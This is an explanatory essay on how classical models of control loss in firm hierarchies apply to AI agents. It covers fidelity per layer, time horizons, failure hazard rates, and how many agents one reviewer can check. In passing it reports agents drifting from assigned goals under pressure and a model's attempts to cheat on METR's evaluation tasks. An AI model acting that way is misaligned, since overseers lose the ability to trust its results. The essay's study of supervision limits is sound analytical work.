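# Control loss in hierarchies: which classical assumptions fail for AI subordinates

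## What do the classical models say, and what do they assume?

A hierarchy is an organisation in which every member except the one at the top answers to a single superior. Each rank is a layer, and a superior's span of control is the number of subordinates who report directly to them. Armies, ministries and large companies take this form because their work needs thousands of people, and nobody can direct that many in person.

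Control loss is the gap between what the top of a hierarchy intends and what the bottom does. Orders and reports lose accuracy as they pass through the layers in between. Economists and organisation theorists have argued since the 1960s that control loss grows with every added layer, and some hold that it limits how large a firm can get and still make money. If they are right, it helps to explain why one big firm does not carry on all production, a question Ronald Coase asked in 1937.

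These theories are about people. Companies now also give work to AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little moment-to-moment direction and can direct other agents. An operator can start another copy of an agent, read what it wrote while working, and leave it running overnight. Whether a hierarchy with AI subordinates loses control as a human one does depends on which facts about people the theories rely on. Some of those facts appear as symbols in the equations, but others are harder to spot because the theorists had no reason to mention them.

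### One small firm

Suppose a furniture maker directs five foremen, each of whom directs five joiners. Her firm has 31 people, three layers and a span of control of five. She wants oak chairs built to her drawing. One foreman forgets a dimension when he passes the order on. Another puts a favourite job first, and a joiner told to use oak decides that any hardwood will do.

If each foreman carries out nine-tenths of what the owner wants, and each joiner carries out nine-tenths of what his foreman wants, then the joiners carry out 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of what the owner wants. The nine-tenths is the fidelity per layer, which economists write as α, and the remaining 19% is the firm's control loss. Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), from which most later models descend, defines α as the fraction, between 0 and 1, of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively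 satisfies.

Williamson gave two reasons why adding a layer increases control loss. First, orders going down and reports coming up are each retold one more time, and he cited psychological experiments on stories passed from person to person to show how badly retelling can distort a message. Second, the top executive has a fixed capacity. If she was already fully busy, she can learn about the new parts of the firm only by giving up detail about the old ones, and her instructions to each part become less detailed for the same reason. On this account, control loss occurs even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want, and conflicting aims add to it.

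A wider span removes layers in which control can be lost. In its restatement of the model, *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) shows that a hundred workers need three layers if each superior can handle ten people, and four if each can handle only five. But a superior with ten subordinates has half as much time for each as one with five, so fidelity within each layer probably drops, and the net effect can go either way.

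Management writers worried about the span of control, the number of direct subordinates per manager, long before anyone modeled it. V. A. Graicunas, in *Relationship in Organization* (1937), counted an excess of direct subordinates among the surest sources of delay and confusion, and repeated a rule of thumb that one human brain can handle between three and six others. If the span is limited, a firm has to grow by adding layers. With N workers at the bottom and a span of s, the number of layers is the logarithm of N to the base s, plus one. A firm with a span of five multiplies its production workers by 25 for every two layers it adds, so it can grow very large even with a modest control loss per layer.

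### Why a best number of layers exists

The model needs seven symbols:

- n is the number of layers, counting the top as the first and the production workers as the last.
- s is the span of control, the same for every superior.
- α is the fidelity per layer, the same at every layer.
- w₀ is the wage of a production worker.
- β is the ratio between the wage of a superior and the wage of a direct subordinate. It is greater than 1.
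- P is the price of one unit of output.
- r is the cost of one unit apart from wages: wood, glue, varnish.

Only the bottom layer makes anything. It has s^(n−1) workers, and an order from the top crosses n−1 links before it reaches them. If a worker who does precisely what the top wants makes one unit, then a worker at the end of the chain makes α^(n−1) useful units. Multiplying the two gives the firm's output:

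output = (αs)^(n−1)

The wage bill covers everybody. Layer i holds s^(i−1) people, and each of them earns w₀β^(n−i), so pay rises by the factor β with each step towards the top. Adding up the layers gives w₀(s^n − β^n)/(s − β). Since β is much smaller than s, the β^n term hardly matters once the firm has a few layers, and Williamson's formula leaves it out. Profit is then

profit = (P − r)(αs)^(n−1) − w₀s^n/(s − β)

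Each added layer multiplies output by αs and the wage bill by s, which is larger because α is below 1. A small firm whose revenue is well above its wages gains from another layer. But the wage bill grows faster and eventually overtakes revenue, and profit peaks before that happens.

Suppose that in the furniture firm a joiner's wage is 1, each superior earns one and a half times as much as a direct subordinate, and each chair brings in 3 after the cost of materials. Fidelity is still 0.9 and the span is still five.

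| Layers | Joiners | Share of the owner's intention that reaches them | Revenue after materials | Wage bill | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 0.81 | 60.8 | 34.8 | 26.0 |
| 4 | 125 | 0.73 | 273.4 | 177.1 | 96.3 |
| 5 | 625 | 0.66 | 1,230.2 | 890.7 | 339.5 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 0.59 | 5,535.8 | 4,461.0 | 1,074.8 |
| 7 | 15,625 | 0.53 | 24,911.3 | 22,316.5 | 2,594.8 |
| 8 | 78,125 | 0.48 | 112,100.8 | 111,599.8 | 501.0 |
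| 9 | 390,625 | 0.43 | 504,453.8 | 558,024.7 | −53,571.0 |

Profit per joiner falls with each added layer, from 1.04 at three layers to 0.17 at seven. The owner keeps expanding because total profit still rises. At seven layers she employs nearly 20,000 people, and little more than half of what she intends gets done. An eighth layer would multiply the workforce by five and cut total profit by four-fifths, and a ninth would bankrupt her.

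Calculus gives the same answer for any set of values. Treat n as a continuous quantity, differentiate the profit with respect to it, and set the result to zero:

(P − r)(αs)^(n−1) ln(αs) = w₀s^n ln s/(s − β)

Dividing both sides by s^(n−1) leaves α^(n−1) as the only place where n appears. Taking logarithms then gives the best number of layers, n*:

n* = 1 + ln[ (w₀/(P − r)) · (s/(s − β)) · (ln s / ln(αs)) ] / ln α

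This is a maximum whenever α is below 1. It describes a real hierarchy only if αs exceeds 1, so that a new layer adds to output, and the expression in square brackets is below 1. When margins are so thin that the bracketed expression reaches 1, the optimum is a single layer, with no hierarchy.

For the furniture firm, w₀/(P − r) is 1/3, s is 5, β is 1.5 and α is 0.9. The bracket comes to 0.51 and n* to 7.4, in line with the table. If the fidelity rises to 0.99 and the other parameters stay the same, the best number of layers rises to 74.2.

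When α is near 1, the last factor in the bracket is also near 1, which leaves the cost of one production worker, including a share of the cost of all the managers above, divided by the revenue from a worker who does exactly what the top wants. In the furniture firm that ratio is 0.48, and the firm should stop adding layers shortly before the surviving share of the owner's intention falls to that ratio. Because each layer removes a fraction 1 − α of the intention that reaches it, the number of layers at which the firm should stop is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − α). Cutting the loss per layer to a tenth of its value therefore allows about ten times as many layers.

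Ten times as many layers means a vastly larger firm. A hierarchy of 74 layers with a span of five would have about 10^51 workers at the bottom, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Even α = 0.95 gives a best size of fifteen layers and some six billion joiners. So control loss limits a firm of ordinary size only if fidelity is well below 0.95, at least with these margins. At 0.99 the model still gives a limit, but the firm would run out of customers, wood and people long before reaching it.

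The other quantities have smaller effects. If each superior earns twice as much as a subordinate, the best number of layers, n*, falls from 7.4 to 5.9. A span of ten raises it from 7.4 to 9.4, provided that superiors can manage ten people without any drop in fidelity. The wage share matters more than either of these. If wages take half of the revenue after materials instead of a third, n* drops to about 3.5.

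Setting α to 1 removes the limit on firm size. Revenue and wages then grow at the same rate, and a firm that makes money at one size makes more at any larger size. Martin Beckmann had reached much the same conclusion in 1960, before Williamson added α. Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* describes Beckmann's model as one in which administrative costs were only managers' wages, which rose roughly in proportion to the firm's size and so could not stop its growth.

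### When fidelity depends on effort

Fixing α and the span simplifies the algebra, but real managers choose how many people to hire and how closely to watch them. Later economists therefore tried to derive both from something more basic.

Keren and Levhari (1979), in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, derive the span from the cost of wages and the time decisions take. In their model, the best span widens towards the bottom of the hierarchy, because narrow spans require only a few extra managers near the top but thousands near the bottom. As speed matters more relative to wages, the difference between layers shrinks, and if wages do not matter at all, the best span is the same at every layer. They cite studies that fit this pattern, in which business firms tend to have wider spans lower down and armies, for which cost is secondary, have more uniform ones.

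Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, had already made fidelity depend on how superiors monitor their subordinates. They found that whether the firm's size has a limit depends on the details of the monitoring. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined these approaches in one model, in which the owner's problem jointly determines each manager's and worker's effort, the wages, the span and the number of tiers. In the optimal hierarchy, both effort and pay fall from the top to the bottom. If the firm grows without better technology, workers put in less effort and earn less, while top managers work harder and earn more, so pay becomes more unequal.

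Qian's firm still loses control as it grows, but it has no best size. According to Goubko and Mishin, its profit keeps rising with size, though by less and less. Williamson reached the opposite conclusion, even though Qian's model incorporates his. The most likely explanation is that the owner in Qian's model can buy effort. A top manager's effort affects the output of everyone below, and there are few top managers to pay, so the owner buys a lot of effort at the top. Losses then concentrate near the bottom, where each one affects few people. A constant α rules out this response because every layer loses the same fraction, however much the owner would pay to prevent it.

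In Goubko and Mishin's own model, from 2008, whether a firm can grow without limit depends on how fast the cost of a manager rises with the size of the unit below. A worker's output is the planned output multiplied by the worker's effort and by the effort of every manager above them, much as in Williamson. Perfect control is impossible because the cost of effort rises to infinity as effort approaches its maximum. Profit peaks at some firm size if the cost of a manager rises more than in proportion to unit size, but may have no peak if it rises less than in proportion. Studies of managers' pay put the exponent of that relationship at 0.2 to 0.4, which points to unlimited growth, but both cases are possible with reasonable values, and Goubko and Mishin call for better measurement before anyone applies the result to real firms.

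Whether Williamson's limit holds therefore depends on what kind of loss α stands for. In their survey *The Theory of the Firm*, Holmstrom and Tirole (1987) separate two problems in coordinating specialists. The first is that processing information takes time and effort, even among people who share a goal. The second is that people with different goals can use private information for their own ends. Wages and supervision address the second problem but do much less about misunderstanding between willing colleagues. If the loss from misunderstanding has a floor that no amount of money removes, Williamson's limit returns.

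### Two objections to the compounding of losses

The derivation multiplies by α once for every link, so an error made at one layer remains an error at every layer below. Marris and Mueller (1980) argue instead that errors accumulate only in proportion to the length of the chain and that good monitoring can limit them. In their model, firms can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this argument because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. If 90% of instructions arrive intact at one layer and 95% of those arrive intact at the next, 85.5% get through both, since the garbled 10% would be unlikely to become correct on their own.

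A worker would normally have information from outside the chain. A joiner who receives an order for a chair with three legs can tell that something has gone wrong, because he knows what chairs are for, what the customer ordered last time and what the drawing shows, and he can walk upstairs and ask. Williamson's model excludes such corrections by assuming that nothing systematically compensates for earlier losses. So α^(n−1) is best taken as the result for a hierarchy in which nobody checks a message against anything except the previous message.

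The other objection is that the layer model probably overstates how much growth harms companies whose divisions run themselves. It starts from a puzzle that Williamson raised in later work and that Holmstrom and Tirole put at the centre of their survey. If two firms merge, each carries on as before, and the new head office interferes only when interference obviously pays, the merged firm should never do worse than the two separate ones. If that were always possible, no firm would be too large, so something must prevent it. Holmstrom and Tirole look for the answer in contracts that cannot cover every contingency. The puzzle does not arise in the layer model, because there a new layer dilutes every instruction in the firm, including the many that a sensible head office would leave alone.

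Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also argue for a more pessimistic theory by modeling how control changes over time. In their model, a boss bases her orders on what she learns by asking questions, and the quality of her questions depends on what she already knows. A little noise at every step can make her picture of the firm drift away from reality until she no longer knows what to ask. They simulated one boss and one completely honest worker over 100 rounds of decisions. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently at an unpredictable moment. It also collapsed in the other two when the simulation ran longer.

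The collapses in this model depend on one exponent. In an earlier version, the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions, and no collapse occurred. The authors thought that unrealistic and raised the relationship to the power of 1.2, citing experiments in which people distort material more when it makes less sense to them. Collapses then appeared. The authors acknowledge that the model proves nothing, but it adds a possibility missing from the static theory, that control can fail between two well-meaning people without any extra layers.

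### What the record of large firms shows

The theory is stated more confidently than the evidence from actual companies supports. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Large Corporations*, Canbäck (2004) counted only about sixty works that dealt seriously with the disadvantages of size, and few of those had tried to measure them. His test covers the 784 largest U.S. manufacturing firms in 1998, all with annual sales above $500 million.

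Canbäck took his hypotheses from Williamson's 1975 book *Markets and Hierarchies*, which names four ways in which size hurts a firm. Employees lose commitment when they cannot see what their work is for. Senior managers become insulated from the rest of the company. Large firms find it hard to reward individual merit. Information gets distorted as it passes between layers. He weighed these against the advantages of scale and of a structure with separate divisions. He estimated all the relationships with structural equation models, a statistical technique that tests a network of hypothesized causes together.

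All four problems grew with the size of the firm, and three of them were associated with worse performance, mainly slower growth and, to a lesser extent, lower profits. Economies of scale and a divisional structure had the opposite effect on performance, which may be why simply comparing size with performance reveals so little.

The exception was distortion between layers, whose effect on performance was inconclusive. It is the only one of the four that corresponds directly to α^(n−1). Canbäck (2003), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, measured distortion by the number of hierarchical levels, which he could establish for 386 firms. This measure counts the places where distortion could happen but not how much happened at each. A firm with ten levels and careful managers would score worse than one with six levels and careless managers. The result therefore does little to refute Williamson's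 mechanism, but it does not support it either.

The other measures are indirect too. Average labour cost per employee is a proxy for lost commitment, and research spending as a share of sales is a proxy for weak incentives. Labour cost was available for only 146 firms. The data come from one year, one sector and one country, and Canbäck calls a hypothesis "confirmed" when the data did not reject it. The fullest version of his performance model also fits the data poorly by the usual rules of thumb, though the fit statistic tends to look bad in large samples. Despite these limits, there is a moderately good case that size harms large human organisations, but a much weaker one that the number of layers causes the harm.

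The sizes of real companies are consistent with the model. At the time of the study, no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten hierarchical levels. Wal-Mart, the largest, had 910,000 employees. The seven layers of the worked example are within the range of real companies, but the 74 layers that go with α = 0.99 are far outside it. Other factors, such as competition, antitrust law and the size of the market, can also keep firms small.

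### Six premises

Four assumptions about subordinates run through this literature: they have limited attention and get tired, they have interests of their own, they garble what they pass on, and each additional one must be paid a wage. The wage enters the model as a routine accounting entry, but the result depends on it as much as on α. If w₀ were zero, the negative term in the profit equation would vanish, and the furniture firm would gain from every new layer even at a fidelity of 0.5, because αs would still be 2.5.

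The remaining two assumptions are rarely stated explicitly. One is that subordinates make their mistakes independently. Williamson's formula uses only the average loss, so it gives the same output whether or not the mistakes coincide. In the furniture workshop, 0.81 can be read as the chance that a given joiner is working on the right job on a given day. If the 25 joiners go wrong independently, between 18 and 22 of them do what the owner wants on roughly four days in five. If they all go wrong together, all 25 do what she wants on 81% of days and none do on the rest. The average is 20.25 joiners a day in both cases.

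Independence matters even more for checking. If two inspectors each miss one fault in ten, only one fault in a hundred gets past both, provided their errors are independent. This kind of screening is central to R. K. Sah and J. E. Stiglitz's models of decision-making in hierarchies. Errors in human organisations were never fully independent, since five joiners with a confused foreman will all be confused, but people differ enough in training and habits that theorists could assume a good deal of independence.

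The other tacit assumption is that a superior can tell good work from bad. Williamson adopts it in passing when he supposes that "superiors are normally more competent than subordinates". Models in which the owner pays for effort depend heavily on it, because a wage can be tied to effort only if somebody can observe the effort. In Goubko and Mishin's model, each manager learns the true effort of every direct subordinate and reports it upwards without distortion. Alchian and Demsetz's theory of the firm, which Holmstrom and Tirole discuss at length, includes a monitor whose whole job is to measure what each worker contributes. The assumption is reasonable in a joinery, where the foreman was once a joiner and a badly made chair is easy to spot.

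| Premise | What it does in the models |
|---|---|
| People have limited attention and tire | It caps the span s. A firm that outgrows one superior's capacity has to add a layer, and every message then crosses one more link. |
| Subordinates pursue their own ends | It lowers α through slack work and slanted reports. In Qian's model the owner can buy some of the effort back, and the price shapes wages and spans. |
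| Retelling garbles messages | It keeps α below 1 even when everyone wants the same thing. Over n−1 links the surviving share shrinks to α^(n−1). |
| Another subordinate costs another wage | It produces the wage bill, which grows roughly as s^n and overtakes revenue. Without it no best number of layers exists as long as αs is above 1. |
| Subordinates err independently | It lets mistakes average out across many workers, so that the top can plan on the average. It also makes a second check worth its cost. |
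| The supervisor can judge the work | It lets superiors notice a shortfall, correct it and tie pay to effort. Without it α could fall a long way before anyone above knew. |

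## Do AI agents tire, and does that let one person supervise more of them?

The first premise in the table combines two facts about people, that they tire and that their attention is limited. A joiner cuts worse joints after ten hours of work than he did in the morning. A foreman can watch only a few benches at once, even when he is rested.

In Williamson's model, the span of control depends only on a supervisor's limited attention. A worker's fatigue can at most lower the fidelity α. If the furniture maker hired joiners who never tired, she might get more faithful work, but each foreman could still supervise only a few of them. Each foreman could supervise more joiners only if the tireless ones also needed less supervision.

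AI agents do not tire. The weights of the underlying model, which are numbers set during training, stay the same while the agent works, so the same input produces the same spread of answers on the thousandth task of the day as on the first.

At each step of a task, the model reads its context, which holds the instructions, the results of earlier actions and much of what the agent has written so far. As this text grows, the agent's work can get worse even though nothing in the agent has worn out. A tired worker needs a night's sleep, but an operator can restart an agent within seconds from a short summary of the job, though the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out.

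### How an agent's work gets worse over a long task

Errors can accumulate, as when an agent misreads a file early on and builds on the mistake for the next fifty steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a plan and all the knowledge they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, and fell further when the context contained the model's own mistakes. Larger models showed the same effect, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

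Models become less reliable as their input grows, even when the task stays equally simple. *Context Rot* (2025), a study by the database company Chroma, found this in tests of 18 models.

An agent can also drift from its goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents one goal and then exposed them to pressure to pursue others. All the agents drifted to some extent, though the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the effect sizes are out of date, but the mechanisms probably still apply because agents still work from a context that fills up.

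*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs in which several models attempted the same kinds of task at different lengths. Success rates fell as tasks got longer, except where the task was trivial for the model. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the decline best fit geometric decay, in which each added step cuts the chance of success by the same fraction. In most of the other eight, a strong model's success rate stayed near perfect up to a critical length and then fell sharply. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model's ability.

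Geometric decay has the same form as α^(n−1), with steps in place of layers. Under geometric decay the risk per step stays constant, whereas fatigue would make it rise. But the comparison included only geometric, threshold and linear curves, so a risk that rose or fell slowly would probably have counted as geometric.

### What time horizons show

The best-known measurements of how AI agents perform on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation. METR gives each agent a suite of software tasks, estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

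METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can keep working for two hours, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for the decline. Suppose that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

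S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Setting S to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8/ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. An agent like this is as reliable in the tenth hour as in the first, and longer tasks fail more often only because they contain more places to fail. Ord suggested that such tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

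People did better on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would imply. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. Ord's formula predicts that this would fall to 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better at noticing and repairing their mistakes, or the figures may mix strong and weak workers. Either way, METR's human curve shows no sign of the expected fatigue.

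Early results for AI agents fitted Ord's model fairly well. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, where the formula gives 19. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in late 2025, fitted less well. Its 50% horizon on the old suite was 289 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported 27. Under Ord's model, Opus 4.5 should have completed 94% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes, but the fitted curve put it at 80%.

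Noise accounts for some of this. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But even the bottom of that interval implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. A commenter on the forum discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* suggested that failures on very short tasks may also have pulled the 80% figure down. METR fits one smooth curve to tasks of all lengths, so a few unexpected failures on easy tasks can flatten it.

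In February 2026 Ord changed his mind, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that the rate of failure declines as a task goes on. If he is right, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second, and a supervisor should watch the beginning of each task most closely.

The curve cannot support that advice, because it compares different tasks. Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task but differs between two kinds of task. At every task length, its half-life is 20 minutes on 30% of tasks and ten hours on the other 70%. At 27 minutes, the agent succeeds on 0.3 × 0.39 + 0.7 × 0.97, or 80%, of tasks. At 289 minutes, it fails nearly all of the first kind and succeeds on 72% of the second, which makes 50% overall. This example reproduces Opus 4.5's 80% and 50% horizons without the risk declining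 within any task, because the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly of the easier kind.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. When the 80% horizon of the type of curve METR fits is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, constant risks that vary between tasks can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can risks that rise within each task. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is about a tenth, so its curve is compatible with all three possibilities.

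Repeated runs can help show whether an agent's risk of failure rises during a task. If the risk is constant, the chance that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task of the same kind succeeds, because the agent faces the same total risk. If the risk rises during a task, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed, because neither reaches the riskier later period.

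Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a declining risk for any model. Comparing runs from different batches suggested that the risk rises on average over at least part of the range for all five leading models in the older release, and for three of the five models in the newer release that could be tested the same way. This evidence of rising risk disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used all pairs of runs but kept only the tasks that METR had timed with actual people.

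The method also assumes that runs of the same task fail independently, that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with task length, and that a two-hour task resembles the first two hours of a longer one. These are strong assumptions, and METR's data cannot confirm any of them. The work has a single author, who had AI assistants do much of the mathematics and then checked it. The paper gives good reason not to infer a declining risk from the curve, but weaker reason to infer a rising one.

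METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. This supports the idea that tasks differ a great deal. A supervisor would gain more from knowing which kind of task an agent has been given than how long it has been working.

### How reliable are the latest horizons?

METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 on this suite, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March, it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% after correcting a statistical mistake (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

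Agents then became too capable for the suite to measure reliably. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The Decoder reported its 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's attempts to cheat.

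METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

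Nobody has measured the length of task at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, the figure that would be most useful to a supervisor who wants to leave it alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but did not have enough tasks to estimate even a 95% horizon with confidence. Under Ord's formula, the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or four minutes for an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that the formula overestimates horizons at high success rates.

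Agents also do less well on real work than on METR's suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the longer tasks take about twice as long as the shorter ones, a constant risk of failure over time would imply a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, on the longer tasks, which is lower than OpenAI's estimate of 35%. As with METR's curve, though, the shorter and longer tasks are different tasks, and researchers choose which ones to give to agents.

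The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data to argue that the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. His comparison is a fair warning to anyone who plans a workforce from a benchmark. OpenAI's rates still roughly doubled or better in seven months, and the comparison does not show that agents are getting worse at anything.

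### How many agents can one person check?

Agents that work for hours without tiring still report to people who do tire. The older theory of the span says little about how much time each subordinate takes up. Graicunas's argument for small spans was a count of relationships. A superior with n subordinates deals with each of them alone, which makes n relationships. She also deals with each in the company of every possible combination of the others, which adds n(2^(n−1) − 1), and the subordinates deal with one another, which adds n(n − 1). The total is

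n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

Graicunas calculated that four subordinates create 44 relationships, five create 100, six create 222 and ten create 5,210. A sixth foreman might therefore add more trouble than the fifth did, but Graicunas did not measure how much attention any of the relationships takes. Most of these relationships disappear when the subordinates are AI agents that work on separate tasks and never communicate. With ten such agents, only the supervisor's ten relationships with them remain.

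Researchers who studied the remote control of robots in the early 2000s, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, counted minutes instead. If a robot can run unattended for a time NT before its performance becomes unacceptable, and the operator needs a time IT to set it going again, then one operator can handle

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT

robots. With 24 minutes of neglect and 6 minutes of attention, the fan-out is five. The operator visits each robot in turn and gets back to the first as it begins to need help.

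A supervisor of AI agents mostly reads finished work, so a slightly different calculation suits her better. Let each agent produce λ outputs an hour, let her check a share q of them, and let each check take t hours. One agent then takes up λqt of every hour, and the largest number of agents she can supervise is

N = 1/(λqt)

Suppose that each agent finishes two pieces of work an hour and that a review takes six minutes, or a tenth of an hour. If the supervisor checks everything, she can supervise N = 1/(2 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 agents. If she takes on 50, they will produce 100 pieces of work an hour and she can still read only ten, so nine-tenths of the work will go out unread.

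Even five agents are too many in practice, because they leave her no slack and work does not arrive evenly. If outputs arrive at random and review times vary as standard queueing theory assumes, the average wait before a review begins is 9 minutes with three agents and 24 minutes with four. With five, the queue grows without limit.

Agents don't tire, which makes this worse. Human joiners go home when their foreman does, but agents can work around the clock. Five of them would produce 240 outputs a day, and a supervisor working eight hours could check only 80. To check everything, she would have to supervise a single agent or share the job with people on two other shifts. Faster agents reduce the span in the same way, because speed raises λ.

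Longer tasks do not necessarily let one person supervise more agents. An agent that takes on jobs ten times as large finishes a tenth as many, but if each takes ten times as long to review, N stays at five. The span widens only when review gets faster relative to production, as when an automatic test can show whether a program works. The formula also holds only if the supervisor understands the work well enough to judge it in time t.

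Interventions take additional time. If half of all outputs need another six minutes of correction, the average time per output rises from six minutes to nine and N falls from 5 to 3.3. Half is a reasonable assumption. According to a September 2026 report by Help Net Security, a technology news site, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed a person to step in.

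The value of t is also unlikely to stay constant all day. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people who watched a dial for rare signals missed more of them after the first half hour. Reviewing the work of a fairly reliable agent is a similar job, because faults are rare. A tired reviewer can keep up with the queue by reading less carefully, which lowers t without making the review more efficient.

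### What reviewers do when the work multiplies

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company where output rose much faster than the number of people who could check it. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

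Developers had adopted AI at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.46 to AI at the level of use reached by the end of the period. The size of this effect is uncertain because nobody assigned the tools at random, and the most productive developers may have used them most. Estimates of the average effect of adoption alone range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

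The load per reviewer roughly doubled, because the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, they approved about half of all pull requests without comment. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

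The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. As λ went up, q and t went down. This is what one would expect if people have a fixed amount of careful attention.

Code quality did not visibly collapse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests never merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that undid earlier changes declined slightly. Pull requests the company labelled AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging but did not go through more rounds of revision.

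These figures are consistent with three explanations. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, the lost human reviews may never have caught much, or the faults may not have come to light yet. The merge rate cannot distinguish between them, because laxer review also lets more changes through. Reversals would reveal a sudden drop in quality, but not security holes or code that is hard to maintain. The figures also come from one company, whose generous budgets and many new projects probably make it a favourable case.

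Public code shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, and it later fell below 30%. Part of that drop reflects a changing mix of projects, since the rate fell only to 40% in a fixed set of active ones. For AI-assisted work in general, the gap in review rates disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor equally, so the shortage of review seems to be concentrated among the people who produce the most. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise finds that most open-source pull requests written by a person together with an AI were closed without explicit review.

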